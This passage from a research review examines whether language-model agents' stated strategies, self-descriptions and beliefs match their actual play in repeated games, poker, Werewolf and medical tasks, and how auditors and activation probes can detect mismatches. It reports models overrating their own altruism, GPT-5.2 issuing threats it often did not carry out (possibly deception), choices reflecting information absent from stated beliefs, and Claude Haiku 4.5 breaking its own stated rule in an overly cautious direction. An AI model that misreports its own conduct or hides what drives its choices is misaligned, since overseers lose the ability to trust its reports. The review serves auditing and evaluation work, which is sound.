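An agent that can talk to its opponent may describe its strategy without being asked. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. Most people played against GPT-5.2. Some could chat with it before the first round of each game, some before every round and some not at all. A program then used fixed wording rules to identify any strategy a speaker had announced, and the researchers checked the program against human coders.

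GPT-5.2 announced a recognisable rule in 98% of the chats before a game and 80% of the chats before each round. People did so in 21% and 3%. To see what GPT-5.2 actually played, Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six standard strategies best accounted for its moves, allowing for occasional slips:

| Strategy | Announced before the game | Played in those games | Announced before each round | Played in those games | Played without chat |
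|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 47% | 51% | 64% | 90% |
| Grim trigger | 17% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Always cooperate | 1% | 5% | 1% | 23% | 0% |
| Another standard strategy | 1% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| Conditional, but too vague to name | 28% | – | 26% | – | – |
| No recognisable rule | 2% | – | 20% | – | – |

When GPT-5.2 chatted only before the game, it seems to have played grim trigger far more often than it announced. But the program that classified the chats labelled 6 of the 18 grim-trigger statements in a test sample as too vague to name, and many of the other vague announcements would also fit grim trigger. The true difference could therefore be much smaller than the measured 26 points, or even zero.

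The moves in games with chat can't settle the matter either, because fewer than one round in six came after a defection. In all the other rounds, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation lead to the same move. The games without chat are more informative, because 46.5% of their rounds came after a defection. In those games, GPT-5.2's play fitted tit-for-tat 90% of the time. It had announced no strategy there to follow, whereas in the games with chat its announcements were part of its prompt. This is good evidence that tit-for-tat describes how GPT-5.2 tends to play, at least under the researchers' fixed instructions.

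Anwar and Georgalos also checked whether each announcement matched the next move. When GPT-5.2 chatted before every round and announced tit-for-tat, its next move fitted the rule in 390 of 436 cases (89%). When it announced grim trigger, its next move fitted in 12 of 14. Most of these checks were easy to pass, since they only required GPT-5.2 to cooperate with someone who had just cooperated.

Threats are a harder test, and they matched behaviour poorly. In 108 cases, a speaker threatened to punish defection when the other player had just defected, but they then defected only half the time. The paper's abstract attributes this to the human participants, but the figure covers both speakers, and GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in those chats. Even if all 14 human threats were among the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 would have carried out between 43% and 57% of its own threats in those cases.

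Some of these threats may not have been broken. If GPT-5.2 responded to a defection by writing that it would cooperate now but defect if there was another, and then cooperated, the analysis would count the threat as not carried out. An agent may also threaten something it doesn't intend to do, which would be deception rather than a mistaken self-description.

### Ratings of character

The largest studies of self-description ask many models to fill in a questionnaire and compare the answers with choices or text the models produce elsewhere, but not in repeated games. In the altruism study described earlier, Andric found that the models overestimated their own altruism by an average of 11.9 points, and 18 of the 24 overestimated it by more than 5.

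Andric's conversion of the ratings runs from 0% to 100%. Reading each rating as the middle of a band instead, which reduces the average gap to 8 points, also changes the results for individual models:

| Result | Ratings from 0% to 100% | Ratings as middles of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates by more than 5 points | 18 models | 14 models |
| Within 5 points | 5 models | 8 models |
| Underestimates by more than 5 points | 1 model | 2 models |
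| Any overestimate at all | 22 models | 21 models |

The average gap keeps its direction after this change, but it would disappear after a larger one, in which a rating of 7 meant choosing generously about 78% of the time and a rating of 1 meant about 22%. That isn't an absurd reading of "strongly agree". The study therefore shows that models rate themselves highly, but it doesn't show how much they overestimate their generosity.

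Under any of these conversions, models that rated themselves more altruistic tended to choose generously more often, with a correlation of 0.36. But with only 24 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

The questions and the choices also covered different things. Many of the 15 questionnaire items are about the advice a model gives users, such as whether it tends to suggest "cooperative and mutually beneficial solutions". The choices were all-or-nothing, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. In a pilot version with a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. A model that describes itself as favouring compromise may be right, but the final test had no compromise option.

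Earlier questionnaires mostly borrowed traits from human psychology. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five traits and were very stable.

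To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. He then compared the models' scores on each trait with the ratings:

| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation between self-description and human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
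| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |

The average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this low figure. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings of the five traits, yet people did not rate models that described themselves as more guarded any higher on it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it well above average. Verbosity may be an exception, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

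He put self-descriptions and ratings on a common scale by measuring how far each model was from the average of all 25, so he didn't have to decide what frequency a rating of 4 represents. This also removes any bias that the models share. If all 25 exaggerated their responsiveness by the same amount, their scores would be the same as if none had. The study can therefore show that the models' self-descriptions don't match how they compare with each other, but not whether those descriptions are inflated overall.

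Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference only just reached statistical significance, in a single test. Still, an auditor who used a language model to check another model's self-description might find agreement that human raters wouldn't confirm.

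### Why might a model misdescribe itself?

Andric and Contreras both suggest that training is partly responsible. Developers train models to sound like helpful assistants, and this may shape what a model writes about itself more than what it does. If so, models' errors about themselves should usually be flattering, as they were for 22 of Andric's 24 models. GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats are an exception because they made it sound harsher than it was. Neither author compared models before and after this kind of training, so the explanation is untested.

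A simpler explanation for flattering answers may be that models tend to agree with statements they are given. Only 3 of Andric's 15 statements describe selfish attitudes, so a model that strongly agreed with all 15 would score 80% for altruism, close to the models' actual average of 77.5%. But 13 of the 24 models scored above 80%, which is possible only if they did not fully endorse the selfish statements. A tendency to agree could therefore explain some of the high scores, but not all.

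Another possibility is that models can't observe their own tendencies and instead describe what a typical assistant would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that language models' self-descriptions are generic. It tests whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour in other contexts, and compares those predictions with ones made from an outside view of models' behaviour. It also repeats the questions with a generic subject in place of the model. More capable models didn't describe themselves more accurately, so this weakness may not disappear as models improve.

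The errors may also come from the questions. In Contreras's study, the models' rankings on direct statements and on short scenarios about the same tendency were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at least one of the two formats must be a poor guide to behaviour. But a question that closely matches the task isn't always better. When Mannekote and colleagues asked which groups of people were more trusting, without mentioning the game, the median correlation with Llama 3.1 8B's play was 0.80. When they asked how many dollars each group would send in the game, the correlation fell to zero. Changing the question made almost no difference for the other two models.

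These explanations can all be true at once, but an auditor can use repeated games to separate them. The auditor can ask the agent how many of the last 20 rounds it cooperated in, then ask the same question about the same log with the agent's moves labelled as another player's. If the agent reports more cooperation when the moves are labelled as its own, its self-report is biased in its favour. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it probably misread the log.

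### Do models know more about themselves than an observer could?

Some experiments suggest that models have information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Binder and colleagues developed the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, without reasoning in writing first, and compared the prediction with its real answer. In a game, the property might be whether the answer is "cooperate". They trained one model to make such predictions about itself and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on those answers did.

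*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that offers a less striking explanation for this result. The work argues that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, they found no further advantage in self-prediction. The paper accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't take this as evidence that they observe their own processing. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor who only wants accurate forecasts, but it matters more if the model is supposed to explain why it made a move.

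Later tests disagree about whether there is any advantage at all:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations written by outside models do, even when the outside model is stronger. The advantage also appears in Gemma 3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, so it can't come only from access to a private chain of reasoning.
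- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed. Training made both much more accurate, but each model was no better at judging itself than the other model was after training on the same data.
- Song and colleagues, whose 2025 study appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

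These studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A model might have useful information about why it gave an answer but none about its sense of grammar. The finding about training is the most practical for an auditor because it suggests developers could make self-descriptions more accurate even if models have no privileged access.

Research on newly learned behaviour comes closer to asking an agent for its strategy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in a certain way without describing the behaviour to them. A model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." It had not been trained to describe itself, so it must have connected its learned behaviour with a description in words.

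*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a more precise test. Researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for the options' attributes, then asked the models how heavily each attribute had counted. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices. The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense, and they couldn't see their earlier choices when they answered. Untrained versions of the models did no better than chance. Even so, the reports accounted for only 25% to 29% of the variation in the weights. The models may also have stored a fact about their preferences during training, without monitoring how they reached each decision.

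This kind of self-knowledge seems easy to create but narrow. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with one of the smallest adjustments the usual fine-tuning method allows. They also reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour by adding a single pattern to the model's activations. This raises the question of whether an auditor could change the behaviour and the self-description separately. But the self-knowledge was specific to each task and didn't appear in every case, so a model that can describe how it writes code may be wrong about how it plays the prisoner's dilemma.

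In a repeated game, the agent can usually see its own past moves. If it reports that it cooperated in 8 of 20 rounds, it may have counted them, as any reader of the log could. To test for privileged access, an auditor would have to give the same log to a second model and ask it the same questions about the first. The most useful questions would be about situations the log doesn't contain, such as how the agent would respond to a first defection. The auditor could then add a defection to the history, have the agent choose its next move many times, and see which model's forecast was closer to the agent's choices.

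## Do agents act on the beliefs they state?

The consistency check asks whether an agent's action is a best response to its stated belief. Best-response consistency is the share of decisions that pass, and regret under the stated belief measures the size of each failure:

Regret = expected payoff of the best action − expected payoff of the chosen action

Both payoffs come from the agent's stated belief. In the stag hunt introduced earlier, hare always earns 3 points and a joint stag hunt earns 4, so stag is the better choice only above a stated 75%:

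| Stated chance that the other player hunts stag | Expected points from stag | Regret if the agent hunts stag | Regret if the agent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that states a 90% chance that its opponent will hunt stag, but hunts hare itself, gives up 0.6 points by its own estimate. That is three times the regret of an agent that states 80% and does the same, yet best-response consistency counts both as failures. A low consistency rate can therefore come from many near-ties in which the agent gives up very little, and only measuring the regret distinguishes these from larger errors. A later section calculates the agent's actual loss, given how the opponent plays.

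### Which games can test this?

As noted earlier, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't test consistency, because defection is the best response to every belief. Repetition changes this, because a defection now can end cooperation later. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. The agent knows that its opponent either plays grim trigger, with probability *p*, or always defects. It can choose between two plans:

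- **Cooperate until betrayed.** Against grim trigger, the agent earns 3 points in every round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Against a constant defector, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 9. The plan is worth 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 21*p*.
- **Always defect.** Against grim trigger, the agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. Against a constant defector, it earns 10. The plan is worth 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 4*p*.

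Cooperation is better when *p* is greater than 1/17, or about 6%. At *p* = 0.5, cooperating until betrayed is worth 19.5 points and always defecting is worth 12, so an agent that states this belief and always defects has a regret of 7.5 points.

Because the threshold is so low, this version of the game has the opposite weakness to the one-shot version. An agent that always opens with cooperation will pass unless it is almost certain that it faces a defector. The experimenter can move the threshold by changing *d*, the chance of another round. When *d* is above one half, cooperation is better if *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than (1 − *d*) / (4*d* − 2).

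| Chance of another round | Belief in grim trigger above which cooperation is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 6% |

A 60% chance of another round best tests agents whose beliefs are spread around one half. The prompt also has to state the chance of another round, because an agent that wrongly assumed 50% would be right to defect under any belief, and an auditor who calculated with 90% would mark it as inconsistent.

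Only the first round tests the agent's initial belief in this game, because the opponent's first move reveals its strategy. If the opponent cooperates, it must be playing grim trigger, and switching to permanent defection would then lower the agent's expected total from 30 to 14. An agent that keeps cooperating through the rest of a long match passes many more checks, but they all test the same easy decision. Counting every round would therefore give a high consistency rate to an agent that ignored its belief in the first round.

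### Good reasons to depart from the best response

These calculations assume that the agent cares only about its own expected points. A cautious agent has another reason to avoid the stag hunt's risky option. Suppose it values points by their square root, so each extra point matters less than the one before. At a stated 80%, stag is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on this scale and hare is worth √3, or about 1.73. Hare is then the better choice, even though it yields 0.2 fewer points on average. At 90%, stag is worth 1.8 and is the better choice.

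An agent may also care about the other player. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that wants to maximise the two players' combined points should cooperate whatever it believes, because if the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 5 + *p* in total and defecting is worth 2 + 3*p*. An auditor still couldn't infer the agent's belief from its action, and one who assumed that it was selfish would find it inconsistent every time.

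The third reason is exploration. An agent that believes the other player has a 60% chance of hunting stag gives up 0.6 points that round by hunting stag itself. If its move leads the other player to hunt stag from then on, it gains 1 point in every later round, so a single later round can make up for the loss. In a repeated game, the auditor therefore has to evaluate whole plans, as in the grim-trigger example, or at least ask the agent whether it was testing its opponent.

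Stating the objective in the prompt removes only some of this ambiguity, because a model may not follow the stated objective.

### How consistent are people?

The rates given earlier for people also need to be compared with chance. They were just over one half in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* and about two thirds in Rey-Biel's experiment. Someone choosing at random among three actions would be consistent with their stated beliefs a third of the time, so a rate of one half is only modestly above chance.

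Both rates come from one-shot games. In repeated games like those of Aoyagi and colleagues, consistency depends on how well a player's own plan fits their belief about the opponent's plan. People may be more consistent when following a whole plan than when making unfamiliar single decisions, but the two kinds of experiment measure consistency too differently to settle this.

Yamin and colleagues point out that tests of whether people best-respond in games, including those of Nyarko and Schotter in 2002 and Rey-Biel, make assumptions about preferences, such as that people prefer more money to less. The assumption about money is reasonable when the experimenter pays the subjects, but harder to justify for a language model.

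### Does the choice follow from the belief?

The closest counterpart for models is *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, which scores best-response consistency in four one-shot games. In one of them, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's earns a bonus of 24, and a player exactly 1 below earns a bonus of 8. An agent that expects the other player to choose 60 should choose 58, which earns 82 points. Choosing 59 would earn 67, and choosing 70 would earn 70. An agent choosing at random would pick the one consistent number about once in 21 attempts, so a match is much stronger evidence that the agent acts on its stated belief than it would be in a game with two actions.

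Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro each played about 3,200 games. Claude Opus 4.8 read their reasoning, without seeing the moves they made, and copied out the move they expected from the opponent. A program then checked whether the move each model made was a best response to that expectation, accepting any move that tied for best. When the reasoning mentioned several possible moves by the opponent, the program calculated expected payoffs using the playing model's own words about how likely each move was.

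When the prompt described how sophisticated the opponent was, the models' choices closely followed their stated beliefs, even when those beliefs were wrong. Against more sophisticated opponents, Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped reasoning one step too early, predicted the wrong move, and then chose the correct reply to that prediction. In the number game, it chose exactly the right number 49% of the time and was within one step of it 99% of the time.

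The models' choices matched their stated beliefs less well when the models had to infer the opponent's behaviour from 30 of its past moves. Choices no longer matched beliefs when those moves were very noisy, but with more regular moves they did match, except against the least and most sophisticated opponents. In the number game, the most sophisticated opponent chose 52 most often. The models identified this opponent almost exactly, yet in 64 of 80 games they chose 70 instead of the supposedly correct 50.

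That choice may have been sensible. Choosing 50 instead of 70 gives up 20 points for a 24-point bonus if the opponent chooses 52, so it raises the average score only if the opponent does so more than five sixths of the time. The software drew the opponent's moves at random, and under the paper's formula it would pick 52 only about 76% of the time. Choosing 50 was therefore worth about 68 points on average, less than the certain 70. A model that expected 52 to be likely but far from certain would have been right to avoid 50. An auditor who records only the move the model thinks most likely can report an inconsistency that the model's full belief would explain.

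The paper gives no overall consistency rate to compare with the rates for people. According to the paper, the agreement it found is probably an upper estimate, because the comparison leaves out games in which the belief or the action couldn't be matched to a level of reasoning, and confused reasoning is more common in those games.

Poker requires more steps between belief and action, and a model can fail at any of them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates two steps, from the model's reasoning to its stated decision and from that decision to its move. The second step rarely failed, with the move contradicting the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is an easy test because the model only has to repeat a decision it has just written.

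Even so, a poor method can make models seem to contradict themselves. These rates come from replies in which the model gave its decision on a labelled line. When Wang used a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked up an action that the model had mentioned only in passing.

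To test the first step, Wang had Haiku and DeepSeek write out their equity (roughly their chance of winning the hand) and the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it) before each decision. The prompt also gave them a rule to restate and apply: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly, then called instead of raising because it considered the hand marginal.

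The table covers decisions that differed from a reference player, which applied much the same rule to an equity estimated by simulation:

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate estimate of equity | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the model's own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision, near the threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

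Haiku broke its stated rule 218 times and was too cautious in 217 of those cases, whereas random slips in arithmetic would have gone in both directions. In a further test, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing it, cut the rate of violations from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku evidently could compare two numbers, and much of the problem was a habit that the prompt could change.

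Haiku could break the rule and still be best responding, though. Calling is already profitable with a 42% chance of winning, because it needs only a 16.7% chance to break even. Whether raising would be better depends on how the other players would react, which neither of Haiku's numbers accounts for. The rule came from the prompt and is a simplification of good poker. The result shows that Haiku often didn't do what its stated reasoning implied, but not how many points Haiku expected to lose by it.

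### Is the stated belief the one behind the choice?

An agent's choices can depend on something it doesn't report. Yamin and colleagues tested for this without assuming anything about the agent's preferences. They used four medical tasks, such as detecting structural heart disease from a patient's records. In one session, they asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they gave it the same information and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

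Suppose a model reports a 60% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If its reports reflect all the information it used, about the same share of patients should be ill in both groups. If 80% of the first group are ill and only 40% of the second, the model used information that its reports left out. The model's preferences can't explain this difference. A model that puts more weight on avoiding missed illnesses will diagnose more patients, but that doesn't help it identify which patients with the same reported probability are ill.

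All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the strongest models. For Llama 4 Scout, adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15%. The average reduction was 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with high reasoning, and the 95% interval included zero for two of these three configurations.

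Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved with beliefs. As the stated probability of illness rises, a model should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly did so, six showed no clear violation, and one, Llama 4 Scout on children's fevers, shifted slightly the wrong way. A model needs to pass both tests, because one that reported random probabilities and chose at random would pass the first. Passing both would show only that some roughly rational agent holding the stated belief could have made the same choices, which doesn't prove that the belief is sincere.

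A model can also fail the test without concealing anything. If the probability it reports varies between sessions around a steadier estimate, its choice in another session will provide some information about that estimate that the report doesn't. An auditor should average several reports for each patient to reduce this problem before concluding that the model has information it doesn't report.

The same test would work in a repeated game in which both players move at once. The auditor would take all the rounds in which the agent gave a 60% chance that its opponent would cooperate, then compare how often the opponent did so when the agent cooperated and when it defected. Because the agent can't see or influence the opponent's move in the same round, if the opponent cooperated much more often when the agent did, the agent's choices must have reflected something that its forecast left out.

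Okcu and colleagues looked at the reverse case, in which a model reports something correctly but makes a move that ignores it. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still moved that way. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

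A larger analysis tracked the model's beliefs and preferred move as it reasoned. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points, made the model choose a direction and separately asked it six questions about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions correctly throughout. Its beliefs may have changed about something the questions didn't cover, such as the best route. Its answers also helped predict whether it would soon switch to a worse move.

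The model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. If an auditor takes a belief from the last few sentences, the model may have written it after the choice was fixed.

Changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move whenever it had given its original choice a probability below 70%. It switched in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 95% or more, while a neutral sentence changed the move only 9.6% of the time. But the inserted sentence was about which move to make, not about the maze, so a written belief about the surroundings or an opponent might not have the same influence.

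The maze study also calculated regret, using a belief decoded from the network's activations instead of the model's reports. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved afterwards. The researchers inferred the values used to calculate these losses from the model's own moves. Even after reasoning, those values correctly predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The decoded belief about the model's position also became vaguer after reasoning. Averaging over more possible positions tends to bring the values of the four moves closer together, which can reduce regret even if the model is no better at acting on its beliefs.

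### Beliefs that someone else supplies

Researchers can also give agents beliefs, and the evidence on whether agents act on them varies greatly with the kind of belief. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assigned agents a greedy, fair or selfless character in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. In this version, the players had up to five rounds to agree, and both earned nothing if they failed. Six models played 2,700 games in total.

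The agents almost always picked an opening strategy that suited their assigned character:

| Assigned character | Opening strategy that fits | Games in which the agent chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy or very greedy | 896 of 899 (99.7%) |
| Fair | Fair | 848 of 900 (94.2%) |
| Selfless | Generous or very generous | 740 of 899 (82.3%) |

These figures come from a corrected analysis that Yadav and colleagues published in October 2026. They call the characters "prosocial beliefs", but the characters are instructions on how to behave and contain no prediction about the other player. The study therefore measures how well agents follow instructions, and there is no best response to calculate. The instructions were also easy to follow, because the agents chose from a list of strategies with names such as proposing "greedily" or "fairly".

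The amounts of money fitted the characters less well. Greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% of the pot on average. The researchers expected a greedy person to open by asking for 70% or more, but a greedy player might then give up some of that to reach a deal.

In the Werewolf games of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, the agents mostly didn't act on the beliefs they were given about their opponents. A separate program used fixed rules to update the probability of each player's hidden role after every claim, vote or death, then added a summary to the agent's prompt. The agents, all running on deepseek-chat, acted in line with these beliefs only about 21% of the time.

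Random voting would have produced a rate not far below that. In a nine-player game, an agent voting at random picks the program's top suspect one time in eight at the start and one time in five when five other players remain. Agents also had good reasons to ignore the program's advice. The prompt told them to treat the beliefs as subjective signals, not as the truth, and a werewolf gains nothing by voting out its own teammate when the program suspects one. The researchers tried prompts that encouraged or required agents to follow the program more closely, but rejected them as unreliable.

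Yet the side trying to find the werewolves won more often when agents could see the beliefs. In 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, that side won 39% of the time with the beliefs and 20.5% without them. The study leaves the cause unresolved. In other games, giving the beliefs only to the werewolves helped their opponents more than giving the beliefs only to those opponents, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the opponents used the beliefs to find werewolves.

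The low consistency rate is also hard to interpret because the program often had little evidence. Voting for the second suspect instead of the first barely affects the chance of winning when several players look almost equally suspicious, but voting against the evidence can lose the game when one player is very likely to be a werewolf. The 21% figure counts both choices as the same failure. Measuring regret under the program's belief would distinguish them.

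## Do a model's internal representations agree with what it says?

An agent's stated belief can be wrong because the network never computed the right answer, or because it computed the answer but didn't output it. Asking the agent more questions won't distinguish these cases, but researchers with access to the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt, can look for the answer there. They usually use a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from the activations.

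### How a probe reads a belief

In the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, each player chooses between two actions, A and B, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. They build a probe for that probability as follows:

1. They give the model a prompt with the payoffs and the moves so far, and ask for its next move as a single letter.
2. As the model processes the last token of the prompt, just before it writes the letter, they record the activations of one layer.
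3. They label the record with the opponent's true probability of playing A, which they know because they set it.
4. After thousands of games, they fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations.

The formula is *s* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *W* holds a weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. With two actions, it gives two scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. For example, scores of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B become 69% and 31%. The researchers call these probabilities the model's internal belief.

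This training changes only the probe and leaves the language model as it was. The researchers used 2,600 of the 4,000 games to fit the weights, 600 to choose settings such as the layer, and 800 to test the result. They kept the formula simple because a more flexible probe might learn to solve the game on its own.

To get the stated belief, they gave the model the same prompt but ended it with a question about the opponent's most likely probabilities. When the answer was a single item, such as a card, they read the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

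### Where probes beat words

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the matrix games, the experimenters drew both players' past moves at random, so the models had not made the moves that the prompt attributed to them. The second game was a version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, a word game in which three players know a secret word and a fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, then all four vote on who the chameleon is.

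| What the model had to infer | Game | Test games | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's probability of each action | Matrix game | 800 | Probe |
| Equilibrium strategies, from the payoffs alone | Matrix game | 800 | Probe |
| Opponent's card | Kuhn poker | 400 | Probe |
| Who the chameleon is | The Chameleon | 230 | Probe |
| The secret word | The Chameleon | 230 | Verbal report |

The researchers blame the exception on their method. Cards run from 1 to 20 in every game, but the possible secret words have no order and change with each category, so a simple trained probe couldn't predict them. The researchers instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's internal code for each word. This method used no training on correct answers, and it was the only one that did worse than the verbal report.

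That raises a doubt about the other four comparisons, because each probe was trained on many games with the answers attached, while the model was given no such examples. Suppose an opponent has played A in all three rounds so far. The question asked for the most likely strategy, which is to play A every time. But the experimenters drew the opponents' strategies so that every probability of playing A was equally likely, which makes the average probability 80% after those three moves. An answer of 100% would be off by 20 percentage points on average, and an answer of 80% by 13. A probe can learn from its training games to answer closer to 80%, but the experimenters never told the model how they chose its opponents. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training and from the wording of the question.

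Both kinds of belief became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. In these tests, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which it faced. When each type had one known strategy, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. It stayed at that level or fell further, in some cases almost to chance, when the model had to derive the strategies from two payoff tables.

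Oddly, the larger models seemed to play best in the payoff-table condition, where Llama 3.1 70B chose a best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models may have gone straight from the moves and payoffs to an action, without first identifying the opponent. A simpler explanation is that in many cases both actions were best responses. The opponent types in this condition differ in their equilibrium strategies, and in a zero-sum game, an opponent that mixes its actions at equilibrium gives the other player the same expected payoff from either action. In the published example, the first type plays A about 51% of the time at equilibrium, and the model can then expect about 6.4 points from either action. If the analysis accepted both actions in such cases, the 94% is weak evidence that the model played well.

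### Do beliefs follow the evidence?

A model can hold an accurate belief at one moment without having revised it correctly. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient tests the revisions by comparing each change in a belief, measured in log-odds, with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

Take the earlier example of two possible programs, one that cooperates with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. If *b* is the agent's belief that it faces the first program, the observed change after a move is

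log(*b* after / (1 − *b* after)) − log(*b* before / (1 − *b* before)).

The ideal change is the logarithm of how much more likely the move is under the first program than under the second. This is log(0.8 / 0.4) = +0.69 for a cooperation and log(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.10 for a defection. The agent in this table always moves in the right direction, but only half as far as it should:

| Opponent's move | Ideal belief | Ideal change | Agent's belief | Agent's change |
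|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Cooperates | 67% | +0.69 | 59% | +0.35 |
| Cooperates | 80% | +0.69 | 67% | +0.35 |
| Defects | 57% | −1.10 | 54% | −0.55 |
| Cooperates | 73% | +0.69 | 62% | +0.35 |

The coefficient is the correlation between the two columns of changes. Here it is 1, because the agent's changes are always proportional to the ideal ones. The coefficient doesn't reflect that the agent's changes are too small, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the line that best fits the agent's changes to the ideal ones, which here is 0.5. They calculate both figures separately for each round, across hundreds of games.

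In early rounds, changes in internal beliefs followed the ideal much more closely than changes in stated beliefs. The coefficient then fell for both, and for internal beliefs it was less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama 3.1 70B's slope in the matrix games started near 1 and then fell below it, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence.

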